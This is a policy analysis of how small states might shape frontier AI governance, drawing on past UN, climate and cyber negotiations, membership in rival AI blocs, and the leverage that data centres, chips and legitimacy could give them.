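The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) is a negotiating group whose 39 members have agreed positions on climate change in advance and bargained for them together since 1990. By 2009 they were asking governments to limit global warming to 1.5 degrees Celsius, while most larger countries were discussing 2 degrees. The next year they secured a formal review of whether the 2-degree goal was strict enough. The experts in that review reported in 2015 that 2 degrees of warming could not be considered safe.

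France chaired the Paris climate conference later that year and controlled the draft text in the final days. AOSIS therefore had to work through allies. The Marshall Islands had organised the High Ambition Coalition, which brought island states together with the European Union, many African countries and, near the end, the United States. Lupel and colleagues call the coalition instrumental in securing a goal of staying below 1.5 degrees.

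In the Paris Agreement, governments promised only to hold warming "well below" 2 degrees and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5. Many island states had wanted to keep open the possibility of liability and compensation for climate damage, but the United States insisted on a statement that the article on such damage gave no basis for either. Each country set its own emissions target, so the great powers could accept the 1.5-degree wording without promising any particular cut.

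This case gives the best evidence of the five that small states changed an agreement. Few large countries wanted the 1.5-degree figure at first, and it probably would not have entered the text without the islands. It has not stopped the warming. In June 2024, the World Meteorological Organization expected temperatures to pass 1.5 degrees at least temporarily within five years. But the wording has gained legal weight. Vanuatu led the General Assembly effort to ask the International Court of Justice about states' duties on climate change, and in July 2025 the court treated 1.5 degrees as the Paris Agreement's primary temperature goal.

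The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) had advantages that would be hard to copy. Its members faced the same physical danger, worked on one subject for 25 years, and could express their demand as a single number that scientists could test. A right to be warned of serious AI incidents is comparably simple, but small states have no similar alliance on AI to keep asking for it.

### Singapore and the cyber talks

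Gafoor chaired the 2021–25 cyber working group that Balakrishnan later cited as an example, so a diplomat from the country that convenes the forum led the drafting for more than four years. Russia had sponsored the resolution that created the group and wanted a new treaty, while the United States and its allies preferred to apply existing law and voluntary norms. The group worked by consensus, so any country could block an agreement.

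Gafoor produced three annual progress reports and a final report that all governments accepted. In May 2024 the UN opened a directory of officials whom other countries can contact during a cyber incident. The final report, adopted in July 2025, set up a permanent UN mechanism to continue the talks. Developing countries, many of them small, had pressed for a separate discussion group on capacity-building, and the new mechanism includes one.

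These were useful results, but none made a cyber power give up a capability or accept a new binding rule. Washington and Moscow both wanted the talks to continue in some form, and each could block the other's preferred outcome, so a patient chair was valuable because they needed someone else to write the compromise. It is much less clear what a chair could have done if either had walked out.

The contact directory is the closest precedent for a wider version of the US–China AI incident channel. Any government can nominate an official, whether or not it has powerful technology, and more than a hundred have done so. Small states could propose adding AI incidents to the directory or building a similar one. Neither option would require the United States or China to reveal how its models work. Small states would have officials to call, but a directory would not oblige any government to warn them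 of an incident.

### The AI panel and the Global Dialogue

The fifth case is about AI itself. In the Global Digital Compact, governments agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, leaving the details to a separate negotiation. The president of the General Assembly chose Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica and Héctor Gómez Hernández of Spain to run it, according to *Spain and Costa Rica will act as co-facilitators in consultations* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). Costa Rica, a country of about 5 million people, therefore shared responsibility for drafting the terms of the UN's main new AI institutions.

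At the February 2024 consultation, Costa Rica's delegate said that no multilateral framework guided how companies and universities develop technologies such as AI, and asked for a distinction between safe and unsafe AI. The resolution that Costa Rica's ambassador helped to write contains neither such a framework nor that distinction.

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) creates a panel of 40 experts who publish one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year. The Dialogue meets for no more than two days a year to discuss cooperation and share good practice. Neither may deal with military AI. The third revision, from June 2025, excluded military uses only from the resolution itself, and the final version extended the exclusion to everything the panel and the Dialogue do. It is not clear who asked for the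 change, but it suits countries with advanced armed forces.

Small states got some procedural protection. No more than two of the panel's experts may have the same nationality, and the panel and the Dialogue must each have one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists nominees from Singapore, Latvia and Saint Kitts and Nevis, which has about 50,000 people. The experts serve in a personal capacity, so their governments cannot instruct them.

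The great powers were divided over the new bodies. In February 2024 China wanted the UN to lead on AI governance, while the United States said it did not support mandating new institutions. Russia opposed any new supranational AI regulator. The resolution was able to pass without a vote in August 2025 because it limited the panel to reporting and the Dialogue to discussion.

The United States forced a vote on the panel's members six months later and lost. Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* reported that only Paraguay joined it in voting no, while American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. Among the five cases, this is the only decision the Assembly made despite a recorded American vote against it. It shows that the Assembly can create a source of advice that Washington dislikes, which is much easier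 than regulating American companies.

Small states were prominent again when the Dialogue first met, in Geneva in July 2026. The co-chairs were Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* interprets their appointment as an effort to shift influence away from the Western countries that usually dominate such meetings. The co-chairs chose the main topics and wrote the summary. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, it stresses capacity, infrastructure and the need for developing countries to help shape AI as well as use it. The summary is the co-chairs' own account and does not commit governments to anything.

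The forum does not seem to have spoken as a bloc at any stage. At the Dialogue's launch in September 2025, Teo mentioned Digital FOSS only as one of Singapore's contributions to training (*Intervention by Minister Josephine Teo*). In Geneva, she offered to share "what Singapore has learnt". When the Assembly appointed the panel, Uruguay, with about 3.4 million people, spoke for a large bloc, the Group of 77, rather than for the forum.

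The Small States Group appears to have been equally quiet on the resolution. It delivered its statement on the Pact's review on 17 July 2025, the same day that Costa Rica and Spain circulated their fourth revised draft on the panel and the Dialogue. That statement did not mention AI, and the group's September statement mentioned it only as a tool for sorting through the UN's many mandates. The group may have commented on the drafts privately, or its members may have been content to work through their usual blocs.

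### Comparing the five cases

| Case | Who held the pen | What small states sought | What survived | Did the great powers want it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pact for the Future and Global Digital Compact, 2024 | Germany and Namibia; Sweden and Zambia | A summit, digital public goods, new headings on AI and data | The summit and most of the substance, but not the headings | Mostly, though Russia tried to amend the Pact |
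| Small Five, 2012 | The five sponsors | Explanations of vetoes, and restraint over mass atrocities | Nothing in 2012; a debate after each veto from 2022 | No in 2012; the US, Britain and France did in 2022 |
| AOSIS and the Paris Agreement, 2015 | France | A 1.5-degree limit | A promise to pursue efforts towards it | The US came round late, and China accepted it |
| Cyber working group, 2021–25 | Singapore | Capacity-building and continued talks | Both, plus a directory of contacts | Yes, without new binding duties |
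| AI panel and Dialogue, 2025–26 | Costa Rica and Spain | Costa Rica had wanted a framework for developers | Annual reports and discussions | China did; the US voted against the panel's members |

Controlling the draft seems to matter less than admirers of small-state diplomacy suggest. In Paris, AOSIS won the most ambitious wording of the five without that control. Costa Rica had it in 2025 but got little of what it had asked for a year earlier. A chair who wants consensus has to remove whatever the most reluctant country will not accept, which may include the chair's own proposals. Control of the draft is most useful for protecting procedural points, such as who may sit on a panel, and for ensuring that small countries see a draft in time to comment.

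Demands did better when they had the backing of a committed group that could recruit larger countries. This supports collective action, though not necessarily through the forum. AOSIS needed powerful allies and 39 countries that agreed with each other. Adding another 69 ambivalent countries would probably have slowed it down.

Five cases are weak evidence, particularly since small states and their supporters tend to retell the successes. Some of the forum's influence may also be invisible. For example, Gafoor coordinated the forum in New York while he chaired the cyber talks. He could have used its meetings to test ideas on a hundred countries, but the public record does not show whether he did.

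### Too few diplomats

Research on the General Assembly confirms what small-state ambassadors say about staffing. The political scientist Diana Panke surveyed and interviewed diplomats for her 2013 book *Unequal Actors in Equalising Institutions* and found that countries with larger, better-resourced missions were more active in negotiations, even though every state has the same vote. Small missions could partly make up for this by concentrating on a few priorities. But a country whose diplomats have spent years specializing in fisheries or small arms may have nobody left to follow AI.

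The AI resolution went through six texts in about twenty weeks, according to the timeline in CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* and the July draft: an outline in February 2025, a first draft in March and four revisions by mid-July. For each one, a diplomat would have had to compare the new wording with the old, explain the changes to ministries at home and get instructions.

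Governments had very little time to review the last revision. In a letter dated 17 July, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) placed the text under a "silence procedure" until 1 p.m. the next day. Any government that did not object by then would count as agreeing, even if its ministry had been too busy to reply. The deadline fell at 5 a.m. on Saturday in Tuvalu, so its capital had one working day at most. Larger countries had the same deadline, but they also had specialists who had followed every draft.

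A joint statement saves much of this effort. At the February 2024 consultation on the Compact, speakers for groups had five minutes each and spoke near the start, while individual countries had three minutes. If all 55 members of the Small States Group had spoken separately, they would have needed 165 minutes of a three-hour meeting. Singapore presented their views in just under five minutes. The smallest missions probably gain most, though a country that signs a text drafted largely by others may have had little say in the text's priorities.

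Acting as a full negotiating group takes far more time. In *An Incremental Advance when Exponential Change is Needed*, Rasmussen (2023) told the conference president at the end of the 2023 climate summit in Dubai that he had brought down the gavel while the small island states were out of the room. They had been coordinating the positions of all 39 members. The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) has decades of practice at this, so a new small-states group on frontier AI should expect to struggle at least as much.

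Attendance is a problem too. Tanner and colleagues describe the 2026 Dialogue as a meeting of all 193 UN members, but CADE counted delegations from 163 countries, which leaves 30 absent. The resolution only encourages governments, companies and foundations to pay for travel from developing countries. Travel funding might have brought some of the missing delegations to Geneva, but it would not have given them more staff to prepare.

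The next chance to influence a UN text on AI is due in May 2027, when the second Dialogue will take place in New York. Its co-chairs must consult governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact. At that review, the Assembly may also decide whether to continue the Dialogue, whose present mandate covers only this one further session. Nearly every UN member has a mission in New York, so travel should be less of an obstacle than it was in Geneva. The Small States Group could ask for a sentence on warning affected countries about serious AI incidents if enough of its members agreed on it.

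## Do its members want the same things from a frontier AI agreement?

A promise to warn affected countries about serious AI incidents would probably win wide support in the forum, because receiving a warning requires nothing of a country. Members would find it much harder to agree on limiting large training runs, or on accepting access to AI that depended on siding with the United States or China. More than a third of them already belong to the EU, Pax Silica or WAICO, and the others range in wealth from Switzerland to Burundi.

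Nobody appears to have asked all the members what they want from a frontier AI agreement. The evidence is indirect and comes from the groupings they have joined, one UN vote on AI, and what their ministries have said about AI in general.

### Interests most members share

Nearly every member would gain from a say in the rules, and procedure may be the easiest subject to agree on. *Small States and the UN Security Council*, a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, argues that small states have different interests but can unite on how the Council works. In AI talks, members could jointly ask for travel money or more than a day's notice of a final draft, even if they disagreed about the draft.

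Most also want better access to models and computing power. IMDA printed comments from ten governments at the front of the playbook, and several amount to requests. Estonia's economy ministry wrote that small states often lack high-performance computing, and favoured open-source tools that other countries could reuse. Costa Rica wanted content in more languages and case studies for each region. A Libyan official asked countries ahead in AI to help those "still feeling their way", partly through exchange visits. None of the ten asked for limits on frontier models, but they were commenting on a guide to adoption, so this doesn't prove that they would oppose limits.

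Access includes being free to choose a supplier. In June 2026 Josephine Teo told a summit in Jakarta that performance, affordability and security should matter more than whether a product came from "country A or country B", according to AsiaOne's *Choose value over origin* (2026). She also wanted a mix of suppliers, to avoid depending on any one. A poorer government has even more reason to want a mix, since it may not afford a replacement if its supplier withdraws.

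Members are also exposed to accidents and attacks that start abroad. A stolen model could help criminals attack a hospital in Suriname as easily as one in Denmark, and neither government can do much to inspect the developer. AsiaOne reported that Teo also worried in Jakarta that AI had spread very widely before anyone could be sure of its testing.

Small administrations want light reporting duties too, so they would care a lot about who had to report incidents. Almost all the work would fall on companies outside the forum if only frontier developers had to report, but much of it would fall on the members if the rule also covered every ministry, hospital and bank that had problems with the AI it used.

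### Counting the camps

The forum's membership is public. Singapore Cooperation Programme's *“FOSS for Good” Technical Assistance Package*, an offer of training for 2022 and 2023, includes a list of all 108 members. Comparing it with the membership of the three groupings gives these figures:

| Grouping | Number of forum members | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 17 | Austria, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
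| Pax Silica, by their own signature | 8 to 10 | Costa Rica, Finland, Norway, Panama, Qatar, Singapore, Sweden, United Arab Emirates; probably also El Salvador and Paraguay |
| WAICO | 14 | Belarus, Brunei, Cambodia, Georgia, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Lesotho, Nicaragua, Oman, Senegal, Serbia, Tajikistan, Togo, Zambia |
| None of the three | About 70 | Includes Fiji, Rwanda and Switzerland |

The Pax Silica figure is the least certain. Startmag, an Italian news site, named the first eight in June 2026, and El Salvador and Paraguay appear to have signed the same week. Estonia seems to be an observer. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), from the American think tank ITIF, put the total at 25 signatories by August. The European Commission also signed for the EU as a whole, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). If that signature counts for each EU country, the coalition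 includes up to 25 forum members.

Representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and the 28 partnerships that Asia Times reported were probably with the signatories other than China. Eight more countries joined soon afterwards, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), which names all 37. SESEC is a European project that follows technical standards in China. By November a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson was counting 38 founding members, according to Xinhua's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026). The spokesperson did not name the 38th, so the number of forum members among them could be 15.

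No forum member has clearly joined both American and Chinese AI initiatives, and the United States does not want its partners to do so. *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a leaked State Department letter warning 35 partner countries that they could not belong to both. Reuters reported the same plan in *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026). Kazakhstan, which is not in the forum, had joined both by then. It is unclear whether Washington has sent the letter or would enforce it.

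The split divides countries that have worked together on digital rules. Sweden and Zambia led the drafting of the Global Digital Compact in 2024, and two years later Sweden joined Pax Silica and Zambia joined WAICO. Startmag reported that Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, thought the "digital sovereignty" he associates with the Compact risked leading to "synchronized mediocrity".

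Still, membership is only a rough guide to what a government thinks about frontier AI. Finland, Norway and Singapore are all in Pax Silica, and all three backed the September 2026 declaration calling for binding international oversight. The coalition's AI Opportunity Statement, which promotes wider access to AI and greater use of it, may be a better guide. ITIF counted 35 signatories, and according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), they committed to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Signatories would find it awkward to support a cap on training, and they may include some of the 70 or so Forum members outside the three groupings.

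### The one useful vote

Governments adopted the terms of the UN's AI panel and Dialogue without a vote in August 2025, so there is no record of a split. But in the February 2026 vote on the panel's members, Paraguay, a forum member, was the only country to join the United States in voting no. It seems to have signed the Pax Silica declaration four months later.

At least 33 forum members must have voted yes. Only 85 UN members are outside the forum, and one of them, the United States, did not vote in favour, so they supplied at most 84 of the 117 yes votes. The real number of forum members in favour was probably much higher, but 72 countries did not vote, and small missions are the most likely to miss a vote. The vote therefore shows little open opposition among small states to an advisory panel, but agreeing to a panel does not commit a government to any rule on training or access.

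The Assembly has also held recorded votes on military AI, but they are a poor guide to what members want from a frontier AI agreement, since a country can oppose autonomous weapons and still want access to the newest commercial models.

### Five members compared

**Singapore** has by far the most developed relations with AI companies of the five. It has a safety institute and an open language model for the region, SEA-LION, which users have downloaded more than 200,000 times (Baharudin (2026), in *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*). SEA-LION's developers have built versions of it on models from Google and Meta and on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, so even Singapore's own model depends on both American and Chinese suppliers. Yu (2026), in *Singapore's AI bet shifts from model race to deployment*, described a strategy centred on adoption by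 businesses and resilient access to computing power. Singapore was one of Pax Silica's seven founding signatories and has an invitation to WAICO. Of the five governments, Singapore's has also made the most specific requests on frontier AI: a UN framework convention, testing before deployment and early warning from developers.

**Switzerland** can train its own large model. In September 2025 ETH Zurich, EPFL and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model trained on a Swiss public supercomputer. Switzerland still buys chips and most commercial AI from abroad. It does not belong to the EU, Pax Silica or WAICO, but it has signed the Council of Europe's AI convention. In a comment for the playbook, Alexandre Fasel, its state secretary for foreign affairs, called collaboration among small states crucial and pointed to ICAIN, the research network that pools computing time.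 Switzerland would mostly give help under a benefit-sharing scheme, so its interests resemble a donor's.

**Rwanda** has an AI policy and several working projects, but few people and machines to run them. Its government has turned to foreign partners, including Anthropic, and the two announced an education project in November 2025. Rwanda has joined neither great-power camp. In the playbook, its technology ministry wrote that it was working with others on "the best approaches for the regulation of artificial intelligence", but didn't describe any. Rwanda has been clearer about money and industry. At a summit it hosted in Kigali in April 2025, African governments backed a plan for a $60 billion Africa AI fund, and its prime minister has since asked how a country can be more than a market for AI.

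**Zambia** is the only one of the five in WAICO. It relies heavily on foreign technology, and the Chinese company Huawei helped build its national data centre. Zambia is also one of Africa's largest producers of copper, which Pax Silica wants, but the American warning suggests that it might have to leave WAICO to join. Zambia contributed to the playbook, though its comments do not appear among the ten. Its best-known work on digital rules is the Compact, but it had to find wording that everyone could accept, so the text is a poor guide to Zambia's own preferences.

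**Fiji** has under a million people and no known frontier developer or large computing cluster, so it will almost certainly depend on imported AI for the foreseeable future. It belongs to the Alliance of Small Island States but to none of the three groupings. Luke Daunivalu, its ambassador in Geneva, called the playbook a "valuable guide" and wrote that AI offered "transformative opportunities", but he made no request about frontier AI. Fiji's more immediate problems may be administrative. *Opening Remarks at Launch of UNDP Strategic Issues Brief* (2026), from Singapore's Mission to the UN, listed fragmented data, thin delivery teams and slow procurement among the obstacles that small island states face, though it also praised Fiji and several others for leading on digital services.

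### How they might respond to three terms

The table gives predictions inferred from each country's interests and past statements, since none of the five is known to have taken a position on these exact terms. The cap is the ban on training runs above 10^24 operations that Scher and colleagues proposed. Guaranteed access means a right to use approved models on fair terms. Compulsory reporting means developers must report serious incidents and every affected country hears about them.

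| Country | Cap on large training runs | Guaranteed access to models | Compulsory incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Reluctant; would prefer testing before release | For, if it can keep suppliers from both camps | Strongly for |
| Switzerland | Against a cap this low; open to a higher one | For, mainly as a donor, and would push for open models | For, with protection for confidential information |
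| Rwanda | Against, unless poorer countries got a lot in return | Strongly for, and would ask for local jobs and skills too | For, with help in handling the reports |
| Zambia | Wary; more open to a cap if the UN set it | Strongly for, unless it had to leave WAICO | For, if a neutral body ran the system |
| Fiji | Could go either way; might follow other island states | Strongly for | For, if its own duties were light |

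The cap on training compute divides them most. Switzerland's Apertus, a public research project by two universities, would have broken it. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), and its developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens (the pieces of text it learns from). A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, which gives roughly 6 × 10^24 operations, about six times the proposed ceiling. The United Arab Emirates also trains large models and would have a similar objection. A ceiling of 10^26 would spare Apertus, but it would also allow many of the models that worry the plan's supporters.

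Balakrishnan's remark in September that it was "too late to call for a halt" is the best evidence of Singapore's position. A cap would not stop any training run that Rwanda or Zambia is known to be planning, but both could reasonably see it as locking in other countries' lead. Fiji's position is the hardest to predict. Its long experience of harm from larger economies could make it sympathetic to a precautionary limit, but its only public statement in the playbook is about opportunity.

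All five would support access in some form, which makes it look easier to agree on, but their reasons differ. Fiji might be satisfied with a cheap, reliable service. Rwanda's prime minister seems to want a share of the industry, which a subscription would not provide. Singapore and Switzerland can already buy most of what they need, so they would care more about keeping their choice of suppliers, or about open models that researchers can study and adapt.

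Members are most likely to agree on incident reporting. The EU's AI Act, which covers 17 of the forum's members, already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A duty on developers would give the other members information with little burden on them. Agreement might weaken if the duty extended to everyone who uses AI. Even Singapore tends to begin with voluntary measures at home. Teo said that a planned system of "nutrition labels" for AI applications would probably be voluntary at first.

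### Can Singapore speak for poorer members?

Singapore's circumstances differ from those of most members. It hosts data centres and AI companies, and it can afford its own specialists. It was also the only Southeast Asian country in the founding group of Pax Silica (Fortune, 2025). Its digital ministry told parliament in January that the first Pax Silica summit had discussed "potential new opportunities for leading companies and investors across our economies" (MDDI, 2026). That is a sensible aim for Singapore, but it has little to do with what Burundi or Timor-Leste needs from an AI agreement.

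Singapore's response to the WAICO invitation shows how it handles the two powers. In September MDDI (2026) told parliament that joining any initiative would depend on its objectives, how well it fitted existing relationships and "Singapore's overall interests". The ministry called one-to-one comparisons between initiatives less meaningful than the relationships behind them. It had not announced a decision by early December.

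In 商傳媒's *新加坡擬入中國主導AI組織 專家憂恐引美國科技制裁報復* (2026), a Taiwanese news summary, Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore argued that membership in WAICO could give Singapore more influence over AI standards if the organization proved substantive and independent. Miguel Alberto Gomez, a researcher at the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, thought membership could give Singapore technology it cannot develop itself and reduce its reliance on the United States. Analysts also warned that joining could bring American technology sanctions. Observer status might be a compromise, since WAICO's council can grant it to countries that have not joined, according to SESEC. Washington has not said publicly whether it would object to Singapore becoming an observer.

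A poorer member may have fewer options than Singapore, which is valuable enough to both powers to take its time over an invitation. A government that needs a data centre soon may have to accept the first good offer. If Singapore drafted a joint position, it might prioritise not having to choose between the powers, while some members would rather have money or equipment even if that meant choosing a side.

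Singapore's dealings with companies raise a similar problem. Its 2026 agreement with Anthropic to evaluate models for safety and security could let it learn early what a new model can do. This would make Singapore a better-informed spokesman, but it is unclear whether it could share the results with other members. Singapore's call for more transparency about incidents, which OpenAI supports, is closer to a common interest. As described so far, though, it is a request that companies cooperate with Singapore and several other countries. Other small states would benefit much more if Singapore asked developers to warn every affected government, including those that have no agreement with them.

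Defenders of Singapore's role can reply that someone has to gain access to the negotiations, and that a well-placed chair can bring others in. Few other members have comparable contacts. MDDI told parliament that Singapore has a cyber dialogue with the United States and a digital policy dialogue with China, and that Teo is a founding member of an ITU commission on AI with members from both countries. Singapore has also included others in the playbook and in the UN cyber talks. Baharudin reported that it plans to invest in shared language models and governance toolkits as chair of ASEAN in 2027. Its poorer neighbours could use these.

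This reply is more persuasive about access than about priorities. A chair can pass on a request from Fiji only if Fiji has made one, and so far members have mostly told Singapore about their problems with adopting AI. In its September answer, MDDI mentioned the forum's digital pillar as one of Singapore's many platforms and described it as a way to build capacity by sharing experience, but did not claim a mandate to speak for the members.

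The Small States Group's practice offers a partial solution, because Singapore speaks there only for the countries that have endorsed a particular statement. On frontier AI, Singapore could also share the drafting with a poorer member from outside both camps, as it did with Rwanda on the playbook. Drafting with Zambia, a WAICO member, would be bolder and would make the text harder for either power to dismiss as the other's work.

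### Offers that could unite or divide them

Pooled resources are the safest kind of benefit-sharing for the forum. ICAIN already offers researchers computing time without asking their governments to take sides, and Switzerland has a reason to want it to grow. Open language models would meet the requests from Costa Rica and Estonia, and might help Bhutan, which wants a model for its national language. An agreement that restricted open models would remove part of this benefit, so members who cared about it would have to ask for an exception, perhaps for smaller models.

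Almost all members would accept training and free testing tools, but these would give small states little reason to stay together. WAICO lists capacity-building as its first priority, and Singapore and the ITU already run courses. A country that can get training from several sources doesn't need a group to bargain for it. Incident warnings would give members a stronger reason to stay together, because most have no assured source of them. Warnings are also easy to share, since sending one to Fiji takes nothing away from Zambia.

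Money would be more divisive. Norway, Singapore, Switzerland and the Gulf members would probably have to pay into a global fund, while Burundi and Haiti would expect to draw on it. The recipients could also disagree among themselves. Small island states have long argued that aid should depend on a country's vulnerability as well as its income, which would help Fiji more than Rwanda. The Africa AI fund avoids that dispute by excluding other regions, but that approach wouldn't work for a forum with members in all of them.

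A bargain modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would suit most members, since they have no frontier training to give up. Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates would be giving up an existing capability, so they would want a higher threshold or an exemption for public research. Payments for hosting inspectors or registering large computing clusters would instead go mainly to members that already have data centres.

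An offer of access in return for political loyalty would do the most damage. SESEC has asked whether WAICO's open structure will lead to real pluralism or to its members adopting Chinese-led standards in practice. Under the terms in the leaked American letter, Pax Silica would be just as exclusive. If each power offered chips or models only to countries that stayed out of the other's group, Singapore and Zambia would have strong reasons to accept different offers, and Fiji and Rwanda would have to decide whether to risk waiting for a better one. Members could try to prevent this by agreeing early that no country should lose access under a safety agreement because of the other AI groups it had joined. Singapore wants to keep suppliers from both camps, so arguing for this condition on everyone's behalf would also serve its own interests.

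## Do the United States, China and the AI companies need small states' consent?

The United States and China could agree on limits for frontier AI and enforce most of them without any small state's consent. Most leading developers are subject to American or Chinese law. Outside those two countries, the main suppliers of advanced chips and chipmaking machines are in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, none of which belongs to the forum. A few forum members, chiefly the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, have something the two powers and the companies want. The others would have to get bargaining power from the design of the agreement.

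Small states might have four sources of leverage. They could offer or refuse sites, energy and trade routes for data centres and chips. They could promise not to shelter developers who want to escape the rules. Their support could make an agreement more widely accepted as legitimate, and their signatures could help bring a treaty into force. Governments have tried the last two sources in three nuclear treaties, with very different results.

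### Sites, energy and trade routes

Few countries have much AI hardware to bargain with. Researchers at the University of Oxford found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI.

The United Arab Emirates has the most to offer of any forum member. In May 2025 it announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. It had energy, money and land, but it needed American permission to import the chips. In return for access, the UAE promised to bring its security rules closer to Washington's and to finance American data centres at least as large as its own. That November the US Commerce Department approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips for G42, the Emirati company building the campus. The UAE used its bargaining power to get chips for itself, and the announced terms contained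 nothing for other small states.

Singapore had more than 70 data centres in 2024, with a combined capacity of over 1.4 gigawatts. From 2019 to 2022 it stopped approving new ones because they used so much electricity, and many developers went to Johor, across the border in Malaysia. The pause eased the strain on Singapore's power supply, but the companies kept expanding. Singapore also buys chips, so a dispute with its suppliers would hurt it too.

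A few other members, including Norway, Iceland, Paraguay and Bhutan, could attract data centres with cheap or clean power. Ireland already hosts so many that they used 22 per cent of its metered electricity in 2024. It could refuse to host more, but the EU writes most of the AI rules that apply there.

Being on a major trade route gives small states limited bargaining power. Singapore, Panama and Djibouti lie beside some of the world's busiest shipping lanes. But the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea forbids countries from suspending passage through international straits, and Panama has promised by treaty to keep its canal open to all countries' ships. AI chips are also light and valuable enough to send by air.

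Customs checks and financial records may matter more. According to its accounts for the year to January 2025, Nvidia billed customers in Singapore for about 18 per cent of its revenue, but goods shipped there made up less than 2 per cent. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. The United States needs this kind of help from states like Singapore to enforce its export controls, and any agreement that relied on tracking chips would need it too.

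Some members also supply things that chip factories cannot easily replace. Austria's IMS Nanofabrication builds machines that write the master patterns for advanced chips, and Switzerland's VAT Group is the leading maker of vacuum valves for chipmaking equipment. The factories also use helium for cooling, and Qatar produced about a third of the world's supply in 2024. None of the three governments is known to have threatened to withhold these supplies to influence AI rules, and withholding them would damage their own companies.

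Most forum members have no such assets and gain little from the members that do. Hosts usually negotiate alone and compete with each other for the same investors. Other members would benefit if a host negotiated a condition that protected them too, such as requiring any developer using its data centres to warn every country affected by a serious AI incident. The host would give up little by doing this, but it would have to care enough about other countries to ask for the condition.

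### Developers that might move

A strict limit on training would give some developers a reason to look for a country outside the agreement. A small state could then ask for something in return for refusing to host them. The value of this refusal depends heavily on where the limit is set.

Scher and colleagues proposed a ceiling of 10^24 operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and developers typically get around 40 per cent of that in practice. A thousand of these chips would reach the ceiling in about a month, using less than two megawatts, which dozens of small states could supply. Reaching a ceiling of 10^26 in a month would take 100,000 of the same chips and roughly 140 megawatts, about a third of Rwanda's generating capacity. Very few small states could host a developer trying to break that limit, so few could bargain for something in return for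 refusing to host one.

The number would grow as better training methods let developers do more with less computing power. Running a model also takes far less hardware than training one, so a country that could never attract a frontier laboratory might still host a stolen or banned model and sell access to it over the internet.

The powers could prevent this without paying small states. They could refuse to sell chips to countries outside the agreement, as Scher and colleagues suggested, or forbid their own companies to train models there. A developer that moved to a small state would need a large supply of chips, and the United States and its partners control most of the best ones. A small state that threatened to become a haven could therefore lose the access it wanted.

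International tax talks show roughly what a holdout can win. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum corporate tax of 15 per cent. Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, refused to join until the drafters changed "at least 15 per cent" to "15 per cent". This concession made a later increase less likely. But the rules also let other countries collect the tax if a low-tax country did not, so Ireland had little to gain by staying out for good. The United States won a much larger concession in January 2026, when the participating governments exempted American multinationals from the main parts of the system.

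### Legitimacy

The United States and China did not need small states' approval to start talking about AI. Concerns about catastrophic risks put AI at the top of the agenda for September's Trump–Xi meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The United States needed only eight partners for the supply-chain pact that EconoTimes reported in November.

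Small states' approval is more valuable when the powers are competing for it. China has recruited at least 14 forum members to WAICO, and the United States has drafted a warning to partners that might join both sides, so both evidently care who belongs to their groups. A government that either power is courting can ask for training, equipment or a say in the rules. But this helps countries one at a time, and a joint safety agreement would make their membership less valuable by reducing the rivalry.

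Singapore has used this kind of approval to gain access once before. In 2009, a year after G20 leaders began meeting, it set up the Global Governance Group, an informal grouping of 30 small and medium-sized UN members, according to Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The group argued that the G20's decisions affected everyone and that the G20 should consult non-members. The G20 has since invited Singapore to many of its summits. An invited country can speak but can't block a decision, and most of the group's other members have to rely on Singapore to pass on their views.

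Small states can be pressured into giving or withholding their support. In October 2025 the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, was due to vote on a charge for ships' carbon emissions. The United States threatened to impose visa restrictions and port fees on countries that supported the charge, and members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. A small country that depends on American chips or Chinese loans could face similar pressure over AI.

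### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty delivered

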